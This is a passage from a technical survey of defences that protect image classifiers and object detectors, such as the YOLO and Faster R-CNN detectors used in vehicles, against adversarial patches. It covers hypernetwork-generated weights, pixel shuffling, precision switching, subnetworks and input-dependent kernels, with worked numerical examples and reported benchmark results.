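- Θ has the rows (0.40, −0.10, 0.20) and (0.10, 0.30, −0.50).
- B is the column (0.1, −0.2), and A is the row (0.3, 0, 0.5).
- BA has the rows (0.03, 0, 0.05) and (−0.06, 0, −0.10).
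- Θ′ has the rows (0.43, −0.10, 0.25) and (0.04, 0.30, −0.60).

Both rows of BA are multiples of A. A rank-1 update therefore adds the same pattern to every row of the layer, scaled differently for each row. AdROD uses rank 4, so it adds a mixture of four patterns to each row.

For a layer of realistic size, B and A together have far fewer entries than the full weight matrix. A layer with 256 filters that each cover 3 × 3 pixels and 128 channels has a 256 × 1,152 weight matrix, with 294,912 entries. At rank 4, B has 256 × 4 = 1,024 entries and A has 4 × 1,152 = 4,608, for a total of 5,632, or about 1.9% as many. If the last hidden layer of the generator had 64 numbers, as in Sardino, its output layer would shrink from about 18.9 million parameters to about 360,000.

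For each layer it changes, AdROD has two small generators. One turns a vector of random numbers, z, into A, and the other turns the same vector into B. For YOLO-small, the complete hypernetwork has about 10 million parameters instead of 635 million, which is still somewhat more than the detector has.

The smaller hypernetwork also trained better, reaching a detection loss 45.9% lower than the standard one. This is likely because a standard hypernetwork has to learn to build a whole working detector, whereas AdROD starts with a base detector and leaves it unchanged when BA is zero.

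AdROD changes YOLO's backbone, which extracts visual features, and its neck, which combines features from different scales, but not its output head. The update keeps every layer the same size, so once the new weights are ready, the modified detector needs the same number of calculations per image as the base detector.

*Scaling Laws for Hypernetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses almost the same construction for language models. Its hypernetwork also produces A and B separately at rank 4. It limits their entries to between −1 and 1 and multiplies the product by 0.02, so no weight can change by more than 0.08. Wu and colleagues describe no such limit for AdROD and rely on the training loss to keep the modified detectors accurate.

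### Training the hypernetwork

Unless something encourages variety, AdROD's updates might all be much alike. *Latent Merger* (2026) gives some reason to expect this, because it finds that low-rank updates for language models share a much stronger common direction when a single hypernetwork generates them than when they are trained separately. The hypernetwork in that study took a document, not random noise, as input, so the comparison with AdROD is indirect.

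Wu and colleagues measure similarity with the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if two lists of numbers rise and fall together in exact proportion, and 0 if they have no linear relation. During training, the hypernetwork generates K detectors at a time. For each changed layer n, the similarity score γₙ is the average size of the correlation between the layer's weights in every pair of detectors:

γₙ = average over all pairs (k₁, k₂) of |corr(θ′ₖ₁,ₙ, θ′ₖ₂,ₙ)|

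Here θ′ₖ,ₙ is the updated weight matrix of layer n in detector k, written as one long list. The full training loss is

L = (1/K) Σₖ L_det,k + (β/N) Σₙ γₙ²

L_det,k is the usual detection loss of detector k, which is high when the detector misses objects, mislabels them or places boxes badly. N is the number of changed layers, and β weights the similarity penalty. Suppose three detectors have correlations of 0.9, 0.8 and −0.7 in one layer. The minus sign is ignored, so γₙ is 0.8 and the layer's penalty, before averaging over layers, is 0.64β.

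The penalty applies to the complete weights, including the part that every detector inherits from the base. This creates a conflict with accuracy. If the updates are unrelated to one another and to the base weights, the correlation between two detectors is

1 / (1 + s)

where s is the variance of the updates divided by the variance of the base weights. With s = 0.1, the correlation is still 0.91. To bring it down to 0.5, the updates have to vary as much as the base weights themselves, which could easily damage what the base detector has learned. Wu and colleagues found that raising β beyond a certain point cost accuracy without improving protection.

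Wu and colleagues trained AdROD only on clean images, labelled with the correct object boxes, to avoid tying the defence to any particular kind of patch. Song and colleagues, by contrast, trained Sardino against an attack network. For AdROD, Wu and colleagues used COCO photographs at 640 × 640 pixels, set β to 1 and generated three detectors at each training step. Training took nine passes through the data and about ten hours on one Nvidia Quadro 8000 graphics card. The trained hypernetwork can generate any number of detectors, since each needs only its own random vector.

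The team trained the hypernetwork without patches, but chose the rank, the shuffle described below and some of the rules for combining detections partly by testing them against SysAdv, a patch attack on stop signs. SysAdv optimises its patch for the range of sizes at which a sign appears in real driving recordings. The defence may therefore work slightly better against SysAdv than against other attacks.

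### Shuffling the pixels

Changing the weights alone did not protect the detector well enough, so Wu and colleagues also changed the image that each detector receives. They call this combination functional diversity. *Parameterized Stochastic Ensemble Defense for Object Detection*, a short conference demonstration by Wu, Guo and colleagues, had already outlined how the same random numbers could control both the weights and the image processing.

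The change is a block-wise pixel shuffle, which divides the image into small squares and rearranges the pixels inside each one. *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (2020) introduced this as a defence for classifiers. In that design, a secret key determines the rearrangement, and the classifier learns from images shuffled with the same key. All the blocks use the same rearrangement and stay in place, as *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (2022) explains, so the image keeps its overall layout.

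AdROD obtains the rearrangement from z, the random vector that also produces the weight updates. For blocks of P × P pixels, it divides z into P² equal groups, averages each group and ranks the averages. Suppose that P is 2 and z contains eight numbers:

z = (0.4, 1.0, −0.5, −0.1, 1.5, 0.9, 0.2, −0.2)

The averages of successive pairs are 0.7, −0.3, 1.2 and 0.0. Their ranks, from smallest to largest, give the order (3, 1, 4, 2). The pixels in the block are numbered from left to right, top row first. Under the rule in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020), the first pixel moves to position 3, the second to position 1, the third to position 4 and the fourth to position 2.

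AdROD uses this order for the red channel. It shifts the order one place to the right for green, giving (2, 3, 1, 4), and one place to the left for blue, giving (1, 4, 2, 3). A single block then changes as follows.

| Channel | Top row before | Bottom row before | Top row after | Bottom row after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 10, 20 | 30, 40 | 20, 40 | 10, 30 |
| Green | 50, 60 | 70, 80 | 70, 50 | 60, 80 |
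| Blue | 15, 25 | 35, 45 | 15, 35 | 45, 25 |

The top-left pixel now combines the red of one original pixel with the green of another and the blue of a third, so the shuffle changes colours as well as positions.

AdROD shuffles the pixels within blocks of 4 × 4, so a 640 × 640 image has 25,600 blocks. The 16 pixels in a block can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways. No pixel moves more than three places horizontally or vertically, so a stop sign 100 pixels wide keeps its general shape. The shuffle disrupts fine texture much more, including that of a patch. A block of uniform colour does not change at all, so the shuffle probably disturbs a smooth patch less than a busy one.

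An ordinary detector performs very badly on shuffled images. AdROD's detectors can detect objects in them because the same z determines both the shuffle and the weights, and the hypernetwork learns to produce weights that suit the shuffle. Wu and colleagues compare each detector to a decoder for its own encoded image. A patch that fools one detector is shuffled differently for the next, which also has different weights. In their tests, combining shuffling with changing weights protected stop signs much better than either alone, but it also reduced clean accuracy.

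The shuffle, like the weights, must stay secret to work as a defence. An attacker who knew z could apply the same shuffle while optimising a patch, because they could still calculate gradients through it.

### AdROD-I: ten detectors at every frame

The system still has to merge the detectors' lists of boxes into one. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) describes three common rules. Affirmative fusion keeps every box that any detector reports, consensus fusion keeps boxes that a majority report, and unanimous fusion keeps only boxes that all report. If a patch hides a sign from eight of ten detectors, only affirmative fusion recovers it, but it also keeps every false alarm from all ten.

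Lowering the confidence threshold has the same drawback. A patched stop sign and an area of background that resembles a sign may both receive a confidence of 0.4. Wu and colleagues chose to separate them by how much several detectors disagree. They expected a patch to suppress the sign more in some detectors than in others, and an ordinary false alarm to score similarly in all of them.

The detectors can be compared because they all make predictions for the same fixed set of candidate positions, known as anchors. For each anchor, AdROD-I calculates how much the objectness score varies across the ten detectors. If six detectors give a patched sign an objectness of 0.05 and four give it 0.45, the variance is 0.038. If five detectors give a false alarm 0.35 and five give it 0.45, the variance is only 0.0025.

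At every frame, AdROD-I carries out these steps:

1. It draws ten random vectors and generates ten sets of weight updates and ten matching pixel shuffles.
2. It runs each detector on its own shuffled copy of the frame and keeps all the predictions, without removing duplicates.
3. It ranks the anchors by the variance of their objectness scores, with the greatest disagreement first.
4. It keeps every prediction with a confidence of at least 0.5. Below 0.5, it keeps only predictions from the ten anchors with the greatest disagreement.
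5. It applies non-maximum suppression to the remaining predictions, which also removes any with a confidence below 0.3.
6. It runs the base detector on the original, unshuffled frame and merges the two sets of boxes.

In the example, suppose the class score for "stop sign" is 0.9. The four detectors that partly recognise the sign have a confidence of 0.41. This is too low for automatic acceptance in step 4, but the prediction can still be kept because the variance is high. The false alarm has a similar confidence and would usually be discarded.

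Wu and colleagues tested this idea on stop signs under the SysAdv attack. Predictions above 0.5 were rarely false alarms. Most predictions below 0.5 that belonged to attacked signs had high disagreement, which supports the rule for that attack.

However, the limit of ten anchors applies to the whole frame, and several neighbouring anchors may respond to the same sign. In a scene with two or three patched objects, the anchors for one could take up places needed for the others. The synthetic image tests had only one attacked object per frame, so they do not show how serious this problem would be.

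The disagreement test, like the consistency check for classifiers, misses a patch that hides the sign from every generated detector. The sign then goes undetected unless the base detector finds it.

The merge in step 6 is necessary because the shuffle makes the generated detectors miss some ordinary objects and place boxes less precisely. AdROD-I compares the ensemble's boxes with those of the base detector according to these rules:

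- If two boxes have an IoU below 0.6, it keeps both. Each may show an object that the other source missed.
- If they overlap by at least that much and have the same class, it keeps the base detector's box.
- If they overlap but have different classes, it keeps the ensemble's box if that one has the higher confidence. Otherwise it keeps both.

Suppose a patch makes the base detector label a stop sign "frisbee" with a confidence of 0.55. If the ensemble reports "stop sign" with a confidence of 0.70, the output contains only "stop sign". If the ensemble's confidence is 0.45, the output contains both labels, and the car's planning software has to deal with the contradiction.

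These rules almost always keep what the base detector has found, which helps clean accuracy but also preserves false alarms. Hyper3Def instead drops a vehicle that only the original detector reports, because it also has to resist attacks that create cars. AdROD deals only with attacks on real objects, so it doesn't cover an attacker who projects a phantom stop sign onto a wall.

AdROD-I needs some adjustment for Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector. Its region proposal network picks out areas likely to contain objects, and a second part then classifies them. The generated detectors may pick different areas, so their final boxes do not match up. Wu and colleagues therefore take the objectness scores directly from the first stage and insert a low-scoring dummy box wherever a detector has no box. They also update more of the network, including the final layers that classify and refine the boxes.

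### AdROD-II: waiting for an object to vanish

Running ten detectors all the time reduces the speed on a small vehicle computer from 66.9 frames per second to 5.4. AdROD-II avoids most of this computation by running only the base detector until a tracked object disappears suspiciously.

The defence relies on the detector usually having a chance to see a sign before the patch takes effect. When Wu and colleagues digitally placed SysAdv and two other attacks on a stop sign, an undefended YOLO detector still found the sign from far away. The patch began to hide the sign only as the car got closer, and the detector sometimes found it again for a frame or two.

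A Kalman filter keeps track of each object. This is a standard method that predicts an object's next state from its motion and then corrects the prediction with the next measurement. Here the state is

[x, y, w, h, ẋ, ẏ, ẇ, ḣ]

The first four numbers give the centre, width and height of the box, and the other four give how fast each is changing. If a stop sign is 40 pixels wide and growing by 2 pixels per frame, the filter predicts a width of 42 pixels in the next frame. If the detector then loses the sign, the filter can continue by predicting widths of 44 and 46 pixels.

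The rate of change helps to distinguish an attack from a normal disappearance. A car that drives away shrinks steadily before it vanishes, and an object that passes behind a truck or leaves the frame shows less and less of itself. A patched sign may vanish while its box is still growing. AdROD-II treats such a disappearance as abrupt and proceeds as follows:

1. It adds the missing object to a watch set and continues to predict its position.
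2. If the base detector finds the object again within the next few frames, AdROD-II resumes normal tracking.
3. If the object is still missing after three frames, AdROD-II starts the ensemble.
4. It generates and runs one modified detector at a time, and accepts only detections that match the predicted position of a watched object.
5. It stops as soon as it has recovered every watched object in the frame, or after ten detectors. It then merges the recovered boxes with those of the base detector under the same rules as AdROD-I.
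6. If it recovers nothing for a sustained period, it issues a warning and switches the ensemble off.

In an outdoor test with a printed patch, the base detector tracked the stop sign until frame 125 and lost it at frame 126. AdROD-II monitored the predicted position during frames 126 and 127 and started the ensemble at frame 128, after the third miss in a row. This wait keeps a brief failure from starting the ensemble unnecessarily, but leaves the sign undetected for those first frames.

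Checking the predicted position also filters out most false alarms from the modified detectors, because a box elsewhere in the frame does not count. Unlike the attack detector in Hyper3Def+, AdROD-II needs no examples of attacks to recognise one. It also works with Faster R-CNN without the adjustments that AdROD-I needs, since it uses only the final boxes.

The warning in step 6 can have two causes. The base detector may have briefly reported an object that never existed, in which case the ensemble has nothing to recover and switching it off is sensible. Or the patch may have defeated all the modified detectors, in which case the ensemble shuts down during a successful attack. AdROD-II cannot distinguish these cases, so the vehicle would need a safe response to the warning, such as slowing down.

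The trigger also responds only when an object disappears. The filter's state contains no class label, so a patch that makes the detector misclassify a stop sign but leaves the box in place might not start the ensemble. Wu and colleagues note that the trigger can also fail if a patched sign first comes into view at close range, for example around a corner, because the base detector may never detect it and there would then be no track to lose. They consider such continuous hiding difficult in practice and suggest running the ensemble at regular intervals as a fallback.

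## Can a network switch among versions prepared in advance?

AdROD and Hyper3Def generate new weights while the vehicle is driving. A simpler design trains a family of networks in advance, and the device switches among them. The device needs no generator, and the networks can share most of their memory. If the family is small, the manufacturer can also test every network before sale, which is impossible when weights are generated during driving. The drawback, again, is that an attacker may have a copy of every network in the family.

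Researchers have built families of network versions in several ways, mostly to defend image classifiers against faint perturbations. Published tests against adversarial patches appear to cover only changes in numerical precision, and none used a detector.

### Switching the numerical precision

Networks usually store each weight as a 32-bit number. Quantisation rounds the weights, and often the values that pass between layers, to fewer levels, which saves memory and energy. With b bits, a simple scheme rounds a weight w to

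Q_b(w) = s · round(w / s), where s = w_max / (2^(b−1) − 1)

Here w_max is the size of the largest weight in the layer and s is the step between levels. If w_max is 1, a weight of 0.37 changes as follows.

| Bits | Step between levels | Weight after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.008 | 0.370 |
| 4 | 0.143 | 0.429 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |

One stored set of weights therefore gives several different networks. Some designs store the low-precision weights within the high-precision ones, so the device can switch precision by shifting bits.

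*Double-Win Quant* (2021) found that an attack computed at one precision, on a classifier trained to resist faint perturbations, transferred poorly to the same classifier rounded to another precision. Its defence therefore picks precisions at random, both in training and when the network runs. *2-in-1 Accelerator* (2021) pairs random precision switching with a processor designed for it, to gain efficiency as well as protection. Both papers concern classifiers and faint perturbations.

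How much a random choice helps depends on how well attacks transfer. If the device picks version v with probability p_v, the attack success rate on a single image is

ASR = Σ p_v · ASR_v

Suppose a patch works 90% of the time on the version it was made for and 20% of the time on a second version. If the network chooses between the two with equal probability, the ASR is 55%. If the patch instead works 75% of the time on the second version, the ASR is 82.5%.

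A device with a camera has a chance to recognise a sign in each frame. If a patch defeats the network at four of five precisions and the device picks one of the five at random for each frame, the probability that it misses the sign in ten consecutive frames is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Switching does not help if the patch defeats the network at all five precisions.

An attacker also has only five possible precisions to consider. Randomly choosing a separate precision for each of 20 layers would give 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, combinations. But many of these would behave almost identically, so the number of combinations is a poor guide to how many different patches an attacker would need.

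### Choosing among subnetworks

A device can also keep one set of weights and change which of them are active. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets*, did this with a network whose weights were random and never trained. They searched for a subset that classified images well and resisted attack.

The search gives every weight an adjustable score and keeps the weights with the highest scores. For example, four weights of 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5 might have scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. If the search keeps half of them, the mask is (1, 0, 0, 1) and the active weights are (0.5, 0, 0, −0.5). The full task is

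min over m of Σᵢ max over δ of L(f(xᵢ + δ; m ⊙ θ), yᵢ)

where θ is the random weights, m is the mask, and δ is a change that alters no pixel by more than a small limit ε. The inner step looks for the change that does the most harm to image xᵢ with label yᵢ. The outer step adjusts the mask to withstand it.

Fu and colleagues found that attacks transferred poorly between subnetworks of different sizes from the same random network. Their defence, R2S, holds six subnetworks that keep between 5% and 30% of the weights, and picks one at random each time it classifies an image. They report that the extra memory is about 3% of the model. That matches the size of a single mask, which uses one bit per 32-bit weight to record whether a subnetwork keeps it. Six uncompressed masks would need about 19%, still far less than six separate networks.

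The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs for R2S and for conventional networks that had adversarial training. The attack, projected gradient descent, took 20 small steps towards a wrong label and could change each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels.

| Network | Clean images | Ordinary attack | More effective of two adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, adversarial training | 81.7% | 50.2% | – |
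| ResNet18, R2S | 77.5% | 63.9% | 57.6% |
| WideResNet32, adversarial training | 85.9% | 52.3% | – |
| WideResNet32, R2S | 81.9% | 67.6% | 62.1% |

The ordinary attacker picks one of the six subnetworks at random and computes the attack on it. One adaptive attacker averages the gradients of all six subnetworks, and the other attacks the subnetworks' average output. The adaptive attacks removed between a third and a half of R2S's advantage.

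Auto-Attack, another standard test, lowered R2S's accuracy more than either of the previous two. Under Auto-Attack, R2S on ResNet18 was 51.9% accurate, compared with 46.4% for the conventional network. R2S therefore gained 5.5 points of robustness and lost 4.2 points of clean accuracy.

These results also come from classifiers attacked with small changes to the whole image. In a detector on a vehicle, R2S would probably save little computing time, because it switches off individual weights, and ordinary processors save time mainly when whole channels (the outputs of complete filters) are removed. Fu and colleagues could not find subnetworks with decent robustness when they removed whole channels.

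### Mixing stored sets of weights

Precision and masks give a finite list of versions. A subspace-configurable network instead has a continuous range. It stores D complete sets of weights and mixes them:

θ = β₁θ₁ + β₂θ₂ + … + β_Dθ_D

A small configuration network outputs the numbers used to mix the stored sets of weights. If one connection has weights of 0.4, −0.2 and 0.1 in three stored sets, and the mixing numbers are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, its weight becomes 0.20 − 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.16.

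The method is meant to adapt a small device to known changes in its input, such as a rotated camera. The configuration network receives the rotation angle and returns the mix that suits it. On constrained devices, the method needed up to 2.4 times less working memory and ran up to 7.6 times faster than one larger network trained to the same accuracy on images with all the changes.

A defender could draw the mixing numbers at random and keep them secret, but no published work appears to have tested this against adversarial patches, on classifiers or detectors. The memory saving might also disappear, because three sets of weights for YOLO-small would hold about 22 million numbers, compared with about 17 million for AdROD's base detector and hypernetwork together.

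The secret would also be weak, because an attacker with the stored weights would have only D unknown numbers to average over, which is a small space to sample. A random mix would have to remain accurate too, and training the network for mixes suited to particular rotations does not guarantee accuracy with all other mixes.

### Adjusting the balance between accuracy and robustness

Other networks have a control that makes them more robust at the expense of clean accuracy. Ordinary adversarial training fixes this balance in advance, as *Sparse Mixture Once-for-all Adversarial Training for Efficient In-Situ Trade-Off* (2023) explains. It minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

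L = (1 − c) · L_clean + c · L_attacked

If c is 0, the network learns only from clean images. If c is 1, it learns only from attacked ones and loses much of its clean accuracy. A different balance requires training another network.

*Once-for-All Adversarial Training* (2020) makes the control value an input to the network. A single network learns to behave as if it had been trained with whichever value it receives, and the user can change that value after deployment. The resulting classifiers performed as well as or better than networks trained separately for each setting. An extended version also lets the user trade accuracy and robustness against running time.

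*A Tunable Framework for Joint Trade-Off Between Accuracy and Multi-Norm Robustness* (2025) lets the user favour accuracy on clean images, robustness to dense perturbations (small changes to many pixels) or robustness to sparse perturbations (changes to few pixels). It adds two modules that adjust the convolutional layers and the layers that normalise their outputs. One module makes a linear adjustment and the other takes no direct part in running the network, so neither slows it down.

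Sparse perturbations are the most similar of these to a patch, since both leave most of the image unchanged. But a patch's pixels are grouped together and can form shapes, so resistance to one does not imply resistance to the other. Both adjustable designs are for image classification, and there are no reported results for either on printed patches.

This kind of control can be useful even without a secret. A vehicle could favour clean accuracy in normal driving and switch to favouring robustness after a warning, such as a stop sign that suddenly vanishes. The protection would then depend on how well the robust setting withstands patches, and an attacker could optimise a patch directly against that setting.

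### Do patches survive a change of precision?

Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2026), in *TriQDef*, tested whether patches transfer between precisions by computing them on full-precision classifiers and pasting them into images for networks trained to run at lower precision. The CIFAR-10 patches measured 6 × 6 pixels and covered 3.5% of the picture. Some patches were of the kind Brown and colleagues introduced, and others came from LAVAN, which makes small patches of visible noise. The table gives the attack success rates.

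| Network and patch | 32 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56, LAVAN | 86.4% | 83.2% | 76.2% | 73.1% |
| ResNet-56, Brown and colleagues' patch | 84.4% | 56.7% | 54.2% | 47.9% |
| VGG-19, LAVAN | 89.0% | 85.6% | 79.8% | 77.2% |
| VGG-19, Brown and colleagues' patch | 95.8% | 59.7% | 48.7% | 40.7% |

LAVAN patches lost little of their effect, even at 2 bits. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) also found success rates above 70% at 2 bits. The other patches lost between two fifths and three fifths of their effect. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, LAVAN's success rate against ResNet-18 fell from 99.9% at 32 bits to 66.4% at 5 bits and 55.4% at 2 bits.

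Changing precision therefore disturbs patches, but far too little to be the only defence. Even the lowest rate in the table is more than twice the 7% to 17% that Song and colleagues measured when they tested faint attacks on newly trained classifiers.

Guesmi and colleagues also tested Double-Win Quant against LAVAN on CIFAR-10. The patches succeeded 87.9% of the time at 32 bits, 82.4% at 5 bits, 77.2% at 4 bits and 76.4% at 2 bits. These rates are no better than those of the undefended ResNet-56. They report each precision separately and do not describe random switching, but a network that chose evenly at random among the four precisions would probably have an attack success rate of about 81%. No other weighting of the four could bring the rate below 76.4%.

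The device would do better against these patches by staying at 2 bits than by switching precision. Switching is worthwhile only if the attacker would otherwise compute the patch at the precision in use.

### Why a patch is harder to disturb than a faint change

A patch can withstand larger changes in the network than the faint attacks on fMTD can, because it can have a wider margin. On a classifier, the margin is the score of the wrong class minus that of the correct class, and the attack works while the margin is above 0. Suppose a change of precision lowers the margin by 0.8. A faint attack with a margin of 0.3 drops to −0.5 and fails, while a patch with a margin of 4 drops to 3.2 and still works.

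However, the two attacks can change an image by similar total amounts. A 6 × 6 patch can alter its 36 pixels by at most 255 levels each, or 9,180 in total. A faint attack that alters all 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels each reaches 8,192. The arrangement of the changes must therefore matter as well.

A faint attack of this type moves each pixel up or down according to the gradient, so its success on another network depends on how similar the two networks' gradients are, pixel by pixel. Guesmi and colleagues found that gradients at different precisions had cosine similarities of only 0.05 to 0.25. The directions of the edges in the gradient maps were much more similar, at about 0.81. The researchers conclude that networks at different precisions share a sensitivity to shapes and textures, which a patch can exploit.

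The explanation is plausible, but the similarity of 0.81 is hard to interpret without the score for two unrelated networks as a comparison. The edge descriptions contain no negative numbers, so even unrelated images can have a fairly high similarity.

Rounding can also remove small changes directly. If the levels inside a network are 0.1 apart, a change of 0.02 usually disappears but a change of 0.6 does not. However, a small change often grows from layer to layer until rounding no longer removes it. *Defensive Quantization* (2019) found that ordinary quantised classifiers were less robust to faint attacks than full-precision ones. Coarser rounding helped only when combined with an additional training method, which allowed the rounding to remove larger perturbations.

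Work on speech recognition shows how an attacker might respond. *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (2026) varies the precision of a speech recogniser and finds that its output is unstable on attacked recordings but consistent on normal ones. An adaptive attacker could get past a defence that combined this instability with other signals, but only by adding audible noise, which made the attack easy to notice. A patch is already visible, so an attacker loses much less by strengthening it.

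### Training the precisions to differ

TriQDef is Guesmi and colleagues' remedy. It uses one set of weights at 32, 8, 5, 4 and 2 bits, and trains the network so that a patch produces different internal patterns at each precision. The training loss is

L = L_clean + L_patched + 0.8 · L_features + 0.5 · L_gradients

The first two terms penalise wrong labels on clean and patched images, which each make up half of the training images. L_features compares what the layers produce at every pair of precisions when the image contains a patch. For each pair and layer it adds

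0.5 · (overlap of edges) + 1.0 · (similarity of edge directions)

The overlap is twice the number of shared edge pixels divided by the total number of edge pixels in both maps. If two maps each have ten edge pixels and share six, the overlap is 12/20 = 0.6. With a direction similarity of 0.8, the pair adds 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 to the loss. Training uses smooth versions of these measures so it can compute gradients. L_gradients applies the same comparison to the maps that show how each pixel affects the loss.

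Training at 2 bits from the start is unstable. TriQDef therefore begins with the higher precisions and adds the lower ones in stages.

The next table shows LAVAN's success on CIFAR-10 against TriQDef, adversarial training on patches, and Double-Win Quant. The "new" patches differ from the training patches in size, position or the precision at which the attacker computed them.

| Training method | Familiar patches, 32 bits | Familiar patches, 2 bits | New patches, 32 bits | New patches, 2 bits |
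|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on patches | 51.4% | 39.7% | 77.2% | 65.3% |
| Double-Win Quant | 87.9% | 76.4% | 87.8% | 76.3% |
| TriQDef | 32.4% | 26.2% | 35.6% | 27.3% |

TriQDef's advantage is largest on new patches, where ordinary adversarial training loses much of its effect. With new patches on ImageNet, LAVAN succeeded against TriQDef 37.1% of the time at 32 bits and 30.7% at 2 bits. Training took about 1.5 times as long as usual on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 times on ImageNet, but running the trained network takes no extra time.

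The loss in clean accuracy depends mainly on the precision. On CIFAR-10, TriQDef scored 89.4% at 32 bits, the same as a network without the defence. At 2 bits it scored 75.8%, compared with 78.2% without the defence. A device that switched evenly among 32, 5, 4 and 2 bits would average 81.7%, almost eight points below full precision. Most of that loss would come from the low precision, and a narrower range such as 8 to 32 bits would presumably lose less.

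It is unclear whether TriQDef works by making the precisions differ. Removing the feature penalty raised the success rate of familiar patches from 26.2% to 55.9% at 2 bits, but also from 32.4% to 65.2% at 32 bits. The penalty may therefore make the network more robust at every precision, whether or not the device switches. Computing patches at each precision of the protected network and testing them at all the others would help separate the two effects.

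Some of the reported figures also need checking. The figures 53.4% and 37.1% appear in one comparison as the accuracy of patch-based adversarial training under attack, and in another as its attack success rates. An appendix gives clean accuracies for CIFAR-10 that match those given elsewhere for ImageNet.

All the TriQDef tests used classifiers and digitally pasted patches. The finished network runs at one chosen precision instead of switching. Guesmi and colleagues describe optimising a patch while drawing a new precision at each step, as an option for training and for adaptive tests. They do not report how well such a patch works when it is optimised against all the precisions of the finished network.

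## Can the incoming image decide the weights?

A network can also set its weights according to the image it receives, so that an image that looks attacked passes through different weights from one that looks clean. The device needs no random numbers for this. In some designs, a small extra network computes the weights for each image. In others, the deployed network takes a few training steps on each new batch of images.

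The main attraction is clean accuracy, which ordinary adversarial training tends to reduce.

### RobustDet: mixing kernels

This drop in clean accuracy can be severe in detectors. In *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, Dong, Wei and Lin (2022) report that SSD, a fast detector, scored a clean mAP of 77.5 on PASCAL VOC, a standard set of photographs, and that one earlier method of adversarial training cut this to 48.0. When they gave an adversarially trained detector a little more training on attacked images, its loss rose on most clean images, and more training on clean images raised its loss on most attacked ones.

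They also compared the gradients g from the two kinds of image, which show how each would change the weights:

R = (g_clean · g_attacked) / |g_attacked|²

If R is near 0, training on one kind of image barely affects the other. If R is negative, training on the two kinds pushes the weights in opposing directions. Negative values appeared in the first few layers of the adversarially trained detector.

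RobustDet, their alternative, stores M versions of its convolution kernels, or filters. Before detection starts, a separate network called the discriminator examines the image x and outputs M probabilities, π₁ to π_M, which add up to 1. The detector then mixes the kernels, much as a subspace-configurable network mixes its stored weights:

θ(x) = π₁(x) · θ₁ + π₂(x) · θ₂ + … + π_M(x) · θ_M

Suppose there are two versions, and one weight is 0.6 in the first and 0.1 in the second. If the discriminator outputs (0.9, 0.1), the weight becomes 0.55. If it outputs (0.2, 0.8), the weight becomes 0.20.

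No kernel is reserved for attacked images. Training only requires the discriminator to give similar probabilities to images of the same kind and different ones to images of opposite kinds. For each training image, the loss is

max(0, d_same − d_opposite + 0.6)

where d_same is the distance between its probabilities and those of another image of the same kind, and d_opposite is the distance to an image of the opposite kind. With distances of 0.05 and 0.50, the loss is 0.15, so training continues to push the two kinds apart. Without this loss, RobustDet's mAP under an attack on its labels fell from 41.5 to 37.3.

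Dong and colleagues also tried a training penalty that makes it possible to reconstruct the clean image from the detector's internal features, even when the input has been attacked. The table gives mAP on PASCAL VOC. The first two attacks change each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels to cause wrong labels or badly placed boxes. CWA spreads its effect evenly over the classes, and DAG is another attack designed for detectors.

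| Detector | Clean | Attack on labels | Attack on boxes | CWA | DAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 77.5 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 1.2 | 4.9 |
| SSD, earlier adversarial training | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 18.2 | 28.5 |
| RobustDet | 75.4 | 41.5 | 45.2 | 42.4 | 52.0 |
| RobustDet with reconstruction | 74.8 | 45.9 | 49.1 | 48.0 | 56.6 |

RobustDet lost only about two points of clean mAP and resisted all four attacks better than the earlier method. The results were weaker on COCO, where clean mAP fell from 42.0 to 36.7 and mAP under the attack on labels rose from 0.4 to 20.6. Reconstruction did not help there, perhaps because COCO has many more classes to learn.

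### AW-Net: scaling the filters

AW-Net applies a similar idea to classifiers. Wei, Zhao and Li (2023), in *Revisiting the Trade-off between Accuracy and Robustness via Weight Distribution of Filters*, noticed that adversarially trained networks have a different spread of filter weights from ordinary ones. To explain why, they approximated the adversarial training loss as

L_adv ≈ L + α · ε · ‖∂L/∂x‖

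where L is the ordinary loss, ε is the largest change that the attack may make, and α is the importance given to attacked images. The added term penalises a network whose loss changes sharply with small changes in the image, and this penalty leads to different weights. They concluded that a fixed network will struggle to do well on both kinds of image. The derivation does show why the two kinds of training give different weights, but it does not rule out a single set that works well for both.

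In AW-Net, a second network, the router, examines the image and outputs a multiplier for each filter. If the router's raw output for a filter is u, the multiplier is

ω = (tanh(u) + 1)³

The multiplier is always between 0 and 8. An output of 0 leaves the filter unchanged, 0.5 multiplies its weights by about 3.1, and −0.5 multiplies them by about 0.16.

The router also estimates the probability P that the image is clean. AW-Net uses this estimate in its batch normalisation layers, which centre and rescale the outputs of other layers. Each has one version trained on clean images and one trained on attacked images, and the network combines them:

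output = P · (clean version) + (1 − P) · (attacked version)

This second use of the router seems to matter more than the multipliers. Wei and colleagues scored each design by the average of its clean accuracy and its accuracy under attack. Against one version of projected gradient descent on CIFAR-10, an ordinary ResNet-18 scored 70.5%, multipliers alone scored 68.0%, and the full design scored 72.7%. A simpler system, which used an attack detector to choose between an ordinary classifier and a robust one, scored 71.7%. Most of AW-Net's benefit may therefore come from recognising attacked images rather than finely adjusting the filters.

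For each set of images, the next table compares AW-Net with the fixed network that had the best average under Auto-Attack. All these networks used the same method of adversarial training.

| Images | Network | Clean | Projected gradient descent | Auto-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-34-8 | 90.1% | 50.7% | 46.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | AW-Net | 93.1% | 50.9% | 44.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 69.6% | 25.0% | 20.0% |
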